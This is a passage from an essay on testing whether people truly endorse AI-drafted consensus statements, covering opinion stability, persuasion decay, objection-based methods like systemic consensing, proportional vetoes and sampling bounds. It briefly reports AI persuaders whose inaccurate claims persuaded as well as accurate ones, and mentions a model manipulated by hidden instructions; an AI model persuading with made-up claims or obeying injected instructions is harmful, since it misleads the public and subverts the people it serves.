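Researchers still disagree about how many people hold real opinions on policy. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, an early reply to Converse, used the same interviews to reject the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. More recent research is closer to Converse's view. It attributes most of the instability in people's answers to the opinions themselves, and finds that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, mainly people who know their party's position and agree with it. Participants in the consensus experiments may have more stable views, because they write a paragraph on the question before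 they rate anything.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Some researchers want to use people's moral choices to guide AI systems, for example in deciding which patient should get a donated kidney. They usually ask each person only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, changing the layout so that people wouldn't recognise them.

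The larger of their two studies had 52 people with enough answers to analyse. On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone preferred the same patient, and people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on average. On the other three, where people disagreed about which patient to choose, they made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time on average. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all the repeated pairs.

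Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The software asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on the rest. Answers changed most when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims.

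The near-unanimous answers stayed steady, which is encouraging for statements with very high approval. But in one of those pairs, the patient whom almost everyone chose would gain ten more years of life, would be able to work more and had a relative to support, while the other patient had no advantage on any listed feature. People agreed, and kept agreeing, because the choice involved no sacrifice. A consensus statement can win the same steady agreement by leaving out what someone would have to give up.

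Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years on the waiting list. The 147 people with the steadiest answers and weights relied increasingly on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the rest. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which from a record of choices and need to know people's reasons.

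Mild preferences are probably the least stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on judgements of "much better". The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to worry about approval rates that count "somewhat agree" as an endorsement.

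### After a discussion

In these studies, nobody gave people new reasons between answers. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a December 2024 workshop in Taipei on how Taiwan should regulate AI, where 44 people voted on five divisive statements, discussed them and voted again. Between 30.0% and 53.1% changed their vote, depending on the statement. The highest figure was for a statement that AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, but the average answer to it moved only from −0.03 to −0.34 on a scale from −2 to 2, so the averages alone would have hidden most of the changes.

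Some of these people would have changed their vote without any discussion. The workshop had no comparison group to show how many, and it did not ask the participants again later. Yang and Bachmann also warn that displaying the votes live may have pulled people toward the prevailing opinion.

Deliberative Polls are larger and better controlled. A random sample of people fills in the same questionnaire before and after a weekend of reading balanced briefings, questioning experts and talking in small groups. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues held one in 2019, called America in One Room, with more than 500 American voters. When they followed up about a year later, they found that the participants had voted differently from a control group. A weekend of discussion can evidently have effects that last a year, but an election vote doesn't show whether someone still supports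 a particular proposal they endorsed that weekend.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

If reading a draft persuades people, we also need to know how much of the effect is left when the policy begins. The best evidence comes from conversations, which persuade people more than a single AI-written message does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate a policy position from 0 to 100, exchange messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, and rate it again. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters.

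Among people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI models had initially moved opinions 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of that effect remained. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The two experiments used different models and issues, so we can't combine their results into one curve of how persuasion fades, but most of the effect disappeared in both.

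Moral judgements may be different. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgements was, if anything, slightly larger after two weeks than straight after the conversation. But the experiment had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely statistically significant.

Approval measured minutes after people read a persuasive draft is therefore likely to be higher than their approval months later. Suppose that 70% of people would endorse a policy without reading the draft and 78% do after reading it. If the draft's effect faded as much as the effect of the AI conversations did over ten months, approval would fall to about 71%. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it right after talking to an AI model. The average effect later shrank by six-sevenths, so many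 of them probably returned to their original view.

People can forget a good argument, so a fading effect doesn't show that the original persuasion was shallow. A lasting effect may also rest on bad reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

### An AI system that asks questions

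In an experiment published in October 2026, the AI system had instructions not to persuade anyone. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss one of three policies in groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to get Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting police use live facial recognition in public.

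Everyone read a neutral summary and rated the policy on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, people in a third of the groups prepared by each talking to a chatbot, which asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Another third answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, held their group discussion, and rated the policy a third time.

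| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change from first to last rating, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video group is the most useful comparison for interpreting a repeated rating, because more than one person in six changed their answer after watching seven minutes of something irrelevant. After talking to the chatbot, 30.1% changed their answer. We can therefore attribute about 13 percentage points to the conversation, rather than the full 30 we would have attributed to it without the video group.

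By the end, people in all three conditions had moved equally far on average and in the same overall direction. The chatbot seems to have caused earlier some changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. Li and colleagues suggest that imagining an opponent's reasons gave people part of what a real discussion offers. People who rate an AI-drafted statement alone never have that discussion. If a few minutes of questions can bring out some of the same second thoughts, adding them before the rating would take little effort.

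Writing alone left people less sure that they understood the policy, but more extreme in their views, than those who had watched the video. Participants in the consensus experiments also write first, so we shouldn't assume that writing makes them more open to objections.

The experiment doesn't show whether reflection would raise or lower approval of a drafted statement. People rated policies that they could be for or against, not a text that already included part of their own opinion. A vague statement might easily keep its approval through the chatbot's questions, because people can go on reading it in the way that suits them, or it might lose approval once they ask what it commits them to. The session also took about 30 minutes, so we don't know whether the new ratings lasted any longer than the old ones would have. A related experiment gives some reason for optimism. *General Intellectual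 Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a reflective conversation with an AI system made them more intellectually humble, with no detectable fading after 14 days. But someone can become more willing to admit mistakes without changing their mind about any policy.

### Is a stable answer a reflective one?

There is a good case for treating stable endorsement as a sign of real agreement. Someone who has thought about a policy's drawbacks for them shouldn't be surprised by those drawbacks a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues list consistency over time among the marks of a genuine preference, along with consistency across wordings and a link to behavior. If a person endorses a statement and rejects it a few days later, it would be odd to say afterward that they had accepted it.

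But people can give the same answer each time without reflecting on it. A resident of the outermost house who has stopped hoping for warm evenings may tick "agree" every winter. Someone who agrees with any polite text will agree with it again next month, and a loyal party supporter can repeat the party's position for decades. A misunderstanding can also persist. If one of the five people in the housing group always takes "help for people in work" to include people who have just lost their jobs, they will endorse the statement each time but be appalled by the law.

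Reflection can also change people's answers. In the kidney studies, people wavered when the two patients had nearly equal claims, and they spent longer on the answers that broke their pattern. A person who sees a serious burden on both sides may go back and forth because they are taking both seriously, as Scanlon's test requires. Someone who has just learned that a policy would cut off their neighbour's heating ought to change their answer.

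So stability is better evidence when something has happened that could have changed the person's mind. Suppose 600 people endorse the housing statement. A month later, researchers ask a random half of them again without giving them any new information. The other half first read the best case for and against the statement, including the tax that would pay for the subsidy, the family that loses its income just after buying a house, and a rival policy. In the first half, 264 of 300 people (88%) still endorse the statement, compared with 216 of 300 (72%) in the second half. About 12% of the second half would have dropped their endorsement anyway, for any of the reasons that Converse, Achen, and Zaller and Feldman proposed. The new material accounts for the other 16 percentage points, or about 48 of the 300 people.

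The 216 come closer to reflective agreement than anyone who rated the statement only once, although some of them may have skimmed the material. The researchers should also return to the people who didn't endorse the statement at first, since reasons can also persuade people to endorse it. They should ask everyone again a few months later, because the effect of the new material may fade, as the effect of AI persuasion does. If most of the 48 have returned to endorsing the statement by then, they may have decided that the objections were weak or forgotten them.

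## Asking for objections instead of agreement

Researchers who repeat a question, or attach a cost to it, still ask people whether they endorse a statement and infer from the answers whether anyone would reject it. They could also ask who objects and why. Some organisations and local governments already make decisions by asking for objections, though controlled tests of their methods seem to be rare.

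### Consenting, standing aside and blocking

Sociocracy, a way of running organisations through small self-governing groups, makes decisions by consent. Someone presents a proposal, the others ask questions and react, and then each person says whether they object. If anyone does, the group changes the proposal and asks again.

People can consent to things they wouldn't choose. Sociocracy For All, which teaches the method, calls the space between preference and objection a person's "range of tolerance". Its example is a vegetarian who would object to meat but will eat Brussels sprouts if they are there, despite never cooking them at home. On an agreement scale, this person might tick "disagree" for both meat and sprouts.

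Sociocracy also restricts what counts as an objection. According to Sociocracy For All's *Saying yes! to working and no! to stumbling blocks*, people who object have reasons to think the decision will harm the group's ability to achieve its aim. That makes sense for an organisation whose members joined for a shared purpose, but Scanlon's test concerns what happens to each person. On the island, cutting off the outermost houses would serve the power station's aim but harm the people who live in them. A survey should therefore ask what a statement would do to the respondent as well as to the group.

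Having to give reasons can discourage people from objecting. Sociocracy.info's *Objections* criticizes groups for examining people's reasons for objecting but never their reasons for consenting. Someone who is tired or bad at explaining themselves can consent to avoid having to explain. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking everyone for a reason, whether they object or consent.

Other groups use a scale with four answers: "support", "can live with it", "stand aside" and "block". The first two don't reject the proposal, while "block" does. In *Striving for Unanimity*, a chapter of a guide for facilitators, Kaner (2014) uses a similar scale and distinguishes lukewarm support from majority support with outliers. Both patterns could produce a 90% approval rate, but a group with outliers needs to find out what is wrong.

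"Stand aside" is the hardest answer to interpret, because the person may have no stake, or may object strongly but not want to hold up their colleagues. In an online discussion among practitioners, *Consenting, Objecting and Stepping-Aside*, one facilitator describes listening to how people say "no objection" and asking those who sound unconvincing whether they are "caving to peer pressure". A questionnaire can't record tone of voice, but it can let people answer privately and ask everyone who stands aside what they would have changed.

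### Adding up resistance

Systemic consensing measures how much people object. Open Practice Library's *Systemic Consensing* credits the method to two Austrians, Visotschnig and Schrotta, who published a book about it in 2005. Each person gives every option a score from 0 (no resistance) to 10 (maximum resistance), and the group picks the option with the lowest total.

Suppose that ten households share a courtyard and have to decide where to put the bins. They say whether they agree with each of two proposals, and also score their resistance:

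| Place for the bins | Households that agree | Resistance scores | Total resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the back wall, under the windows of two flats | 8 | eight 0s, two 10s | 20 |
| By the gate, a longer walk | 6 | six 0s, four 3s | 12 |

The back wall has both the highest approval and the highest resistance. The bins would go there under a survey that measured only agreement, but by the gate under systemic consensing.

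But adding up resistance can also give the wrong result. Suppose someone suggests a corner under the window of a single flat. Nine households score it 0 and one scores it 10, for a total of 10. The corner wins on both approval and total resistance, even though one household would have rubbish under its bedroom window. Scanlon's test compares people's objections one at a time, so the highest single score is a better guide than the total. That score is 10 for the corner and the back wall but 3 for the gate. The group yunity, which uses the method, warns that a low total can hide a very high individual score, especially in larger groups, and suggests asking the person who gave that score why they did.

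The Austrian municipality of Munderfing tried systemic consensing on real problems. *Das Munderfinger Bürgerbeteiligungsmodell* (Berger, 2019) describes how a working group considered a street with a school, where a planner had predicted more traffic. The group scored its resistance to 12 proposals and then, for comparison, held an ordinary vote. The mayor's proposal to wait and see whether the traffic came won with nine of the 27 votes. A speed limit of 30 km/h with some inexpensive building work got only four votes, but it met the least resistance. Its "acceptance" (100% minus its resistance as a percentage of the maximum possible) was 75%, compared with 65% for waiting. The group had no power to decide, and the town could still wait and keep the speed limit in reserve.

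Munderfing also had to close some railway crossings. At a public meeting, 42 affected people anonymously scored the options for one crossing. The option with the highest acceptance, 61%, turned out not to be feasible, so the meeting recommended one with 60% to the council. By yunity's rule of thumb, resistance above 25% is considerable and a reason to schedule another look. Berger reports that the mayor was surprised not to hear weeks of argument about the decision in the pubs. This is weak evidence that people accepted it, since Berger's firm ran the process and there was no comparison with a town that decided differently.

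### Exaggeration, silence and the status quo

People can exaggerate their resistance to get their way. If two of the four households that dislike walking to the gate score it 10 instead of 3, the gate's total rises from 12 to 26, and the back wall wins instead. Asking for reasons helps, because a slightly longer walk doesn't seem to justify a 10 unless someone in the household can barely walk.

Anonymity protects people from pressure to keep quiet, but it also makes exaggeration easier because nobody has to defend an extreme score publicly. Researchers can address this by collecting scores and reasons privately, then discussing the reasons without names attached.

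A method that lets any objection stop a proposal favours the existing arrangement, even if people would object to that arrangement more. Sociocracy 3.0's *The Principle of Consent* criticises unanimity for giving power to whoever decides to block, and says consent shifts that power to reasoned arguments. However, someone still has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and in most groups that will be the majority.

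A simpler remedy is to include the status quo among the options. Dialogforum Passau's *Systemisches Konsensieren* (2019), from a public consultation in Bavaria, has people score "everything stays as it is" along with the proposals. In Munderfing, the equivalent option was to let the council decide about the crossing without the residents. It met 96% of the maximum possible resistance, so a proposal with 40% resistance looks much better by comparison.

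The procedure can also affect what people will accept afterwards. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Beyond Outcomes* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2018), groups made a decision and each member could then propose a revision. People revised the decision far less when the procedure had given them an incentive to agree with the winning option than when it had encouraged disagreement, even though the outcomes were the same. People may therefore look less hard for objections after ticking "agree", and harder than usual when invited to object. Randomizing the order of the two questions would show how much this matters.

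None of these precautions can reveal an objection that people don't yet know they have. Heinrich (2019), who teaches systemic consensing, lists this among the method's drawbacks, along with its tendency to draw attention to differences. Heinrich adds that the method doesn't work when the groups' interests diverge completely.

### Giving minorities a veto

In a large population somebody will object to almost anything, so some researchers give each minority a veto in proportion to its size. They build on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same large enough share of the alternatives to it. For a group with 30% of the people, that share is about 70%.

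*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a statement of common ground should pass this test. It criticises the voting rule in the Habermas Machine because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities had influence on average across many groups, but that doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. Chooi and colleagues propose choosing a statement entirely by rejection. Their procedure starts with a pool of drafts, picks a person at random to strike out the one they like least, and repeats this until one draft is left.

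Simulations with 100 people and 100 statements tested several voting rules and measured roughly what share of the voters one would have to ignore before no group could block the winner. On abortion, the averages were 0.1% for a veto rule of this kind, 1.1% for the Habermas Machine's rule and 8.7% for choosing the statement with the most first-place votes. Picking a statement at random averaged 6.1%, which was better than choosing the one with the most first-place votes.

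Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well in mixed populations but could do badly in one-sided ones. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model's statements on abortion averaged 28% if it knew only the topic and 23% if it had read 20 statements from that population, compared with 18% for a random statement. The voters were language models playing invented people, so the results are evidence about the voting rules, not about how real conservatives would react.

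*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) also considers which options each person finds acceptable, since people may still accept the statement they rank last. In this version, people can help block an option only if they find it unacceptable.

Dong and colleagues applied this to data from CoVal, whose participants could flag responses as unacceptable as well as rank them. With four responses, a group can block one if it includes more than a quarter of the participants and every member flags that response and ranks it last. They looked at 319 requests for which at least one participant had flagged a response. In 50 of them, a minority could have blocked a response that at least half the participants found acceptable.

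In 175 of the 319 cases, there was at least one response that nobody had flagged. In 150 of those cases, a simple majority threshold would also have passed a response that somebody had flagged. Someone looking only at the approval figures would have had no reason to look for the better, unflagged response.

But flagging was optional, and Dong and colleagues counted silence as acceptance. They also assume that people answer truthfully. A proportional veto gives very small groups very little power. If one of four options would place a terrible burden on one person in a group of 20, that person can't block it alone, however reasonable the objection.

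### Letting participants check the AI's statements

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues, who generated the five statements on abortion, suggest a safeguard for high-stakes uses that they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the AI's statements together with statements they wrote themselves. The organisers would adopt the AI's slate only if no participant's statement showed that the slate had failed to represent a large enough group.

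With 100 people and five statements, "large enough" means 20. The slate fails if 20 people say a statement by another participant captures their view "excellently" or better, and each of them rates their assigned AI statement below "excellently". The organisers can then run the process again or choose a slate that passes the same test against the comments people voted on.

This check doesn't depend on the model's predictions, because people rate the statements themselves. It would expose a model that was wrong about a fifth of the participants, or one that a malicious participant had manipulated with hidden instructions, as long as someone had written a statement that the neglected group liked better. Fish and colleagues point out that the process would then do no worse than one without AI, however badly the model performed.

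The check would miss a group of 19, and any objection that nobody had stated well. The competition between texts also isn't quite fair. Röttger and colleagues found that people often prefer an AI's version of their opinion to their own, so a polished draft that omits an objection might still beat the clumsy comment that contains it. It also ignores what people think of the statements they weren't assigned.

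For a single consensus statement, the check is almost useless. The required group size is the number of people divided by the number of statements, so with one statement the group has to include everybody. In the housing group, all five people would have to rate the same rival above the AI's draft for it to fail. The fourth participant could write a clear objection to subsidies, give it the top rating and reject the draft completely, and the draft would still pass. Organisers who want to know about that objection need to ask for it separately.

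### What it means when nobody objects

A town of 20,000 people is thinking of replacing its bus routes with minibuses that passengers book through an app. A language model drafts a statement in favour. The council asks 200 randomly chosen residents whether they object, and none of them do.

If a share *p* of the residents objected, the chance of finding no objectors among 200 people would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. So if more than 1.5% of residents objected, we would expect a survey like this to find at least one objector at least 19 times out of 20. The rule of three gives a quick estimate for other sample sizes. When nobody in a random sample of *n* people objects, the 95% upper limit on the share of the population who object is about 3/*n*.

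In this town, 1.5% is 300 people. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or 20 people, the council would need 3,000 answers with no objections. The limit is much higher in small samples. About 17 people saw each request in CoVal, according to Hitzig and colleagues, so a response that none of them flagged could still be unacceptable to around 16% of similar people.

These figures assume that everyone who objects says so. If only 60% of objectors do, the 1.5% limit covers only the people who report their objections, and the limit on all objectors is 1.5% / 0.6 = 2.5%, or 500 people. The share who speak up is hard to know, but researchers could estimate it by interviewing some of the people who reported no objection.

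A single objection can be more useful than any of these calculations. If a resident explains that they couldn't book a ride to hospital because they have no smartphone, the council can ask whether the alternatives would burden anyone as much without first finding out how common the problem is.

A random sample is a poor way to find that resident. Suppose 200 people in the town, or 1%, have no smartphone and depend on the bus. Even if all of them would object, a survey with no objections couldn't rule that out, because 1% is below the limit of 1.5%. A random sample of 200 residents has a 13% chance of including none of these people. If only 60% of them would speak up, the chance of hearing no objection rises to 30%.

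The council should therefore seek out these people. If it interviews 60 of the 200, chosen at random, and none objects, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% of the group, or ten people. It would need about 6,000 answers from a random sample of the whole town to get the same limit of ten objectors. The 60 interviews cover only this group, so the council must also consider who else might lose, such as people who start work before the minibuses run. It should report the interview answers separately, because adding them to the main survey would distort the town's approval rate.

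### Three results for one statement

Suppose the council instead asks the same 100 residents for their approval on three occasions. At first, 90 approve of the minibus statement. Two weeks later, 85 approve, and 75 vote for it in a binding town vote. How many residents supported the statement all three times?

Between 50% and 75% of the residents approved of the statement both times and voted for it. The share can't be higher than 75%, because only 75 of the 100 residents voted for it. It is lowest if the 10 who didn't approve at first, the 15 who didn't approve later and the 25 who didn't vote for it are all different people, which leaves 50 who did all three.

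It is tempting to multiply the three rates:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.57

This assumes that the three answers were independent, so that someone who withdrew their approval after two weeks was just as likely to vote for the minibuses as someone who didn't. That is hard to believe, because many of the people who disapproved at first will also disapprove later and vote no. The true figure is therefore probably above 57%. But it could be lower, for example if some people who disliked the statement voted for the plan because they would benefit, while others who liked it voted no after seeing the fare.

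Researchers can narrow the range by following individuals. If they know that 84 people approved both times, then at least 84 + 75 − 100 = 59 did all three. If they can also link the votes to the earlier answers, they can count the exact number.

### A survey in six steps

The council could put these methods together in one study. The order matters, because each question can influence the answers to the next.

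1. **Ask for people's own views first.** Before they see a draft, residents write down how they travel and what they would want from a new service. Their answers give researchers a baseline for judging whether a draft later changed anyone's mind, and they tell the drafters about burdens that a model might not know of. The main sample should be random, with an extra sample of people who have the most to lose.

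2. **Show rival drafts.** Random halves of the sample rate either the minibus statement or an equally polished statement for keeping the bus routes with fewer services. As in the two-draft test, a large difference in approval supports the inference that people are responding to the policy and not just to a well-written text. With rival drafts, researchers also don't need the correction for acquiescence.

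3. **Ask for objections, with reasons.** Everyone, including those who ticked "agree", privately chooses between supporting the proposal, living with it, standing aside and blocking it. They do the same for leaving the buses as they are. They also describe the worst effect that each option would have on them. If nobody blocks the proposal, the rule of three limits how many people in the town would, after allowing for those who keep quiet. If somebody does, the reasons are evidence about whether the rejection is reasonable, but someone has to compare them with the objections to the alternatives.

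4. **State the costs.** Residents now learn the fare, the hours, the stops that will disappear and the tax that will pay for the minibuses, and they answer the approval and objection questions again. Approval at this point supports the inference that people endorse the actual plan and not a version they imagined.

5. **Contact the same people again.** Researchers ask again after two weeks and after a few months, and a random half of people first read the best arguments on both sides, as in the housing example. Endorsement that lasts through this is evidence of reflective agreement. Some people won't come back, and they may be the ones who disliked the plan, so researchers should report how many of the original sample still endorse it. In CoVal, 685 of roughly 1,000 participants returned for a later study.

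6. **Offer a choice with consequences.** The best version is a secret vote that decides whether the minibuses replace the buses. If that isn't possible, the council could let residents choose between a season ticket for the minibuses and one for the existing buses, and then give them the one they chose. A yes vote supports the inference that a person will accept the plan when it applies to them, although a ticket shows only which service they would rather use. A code that only the respondent knows would let researchers link the choice to earlier answers without learning anyone's name. They should count the people without smartphones separately here too, because all 200 could vote no and the plan could still win with 99% of the vote.
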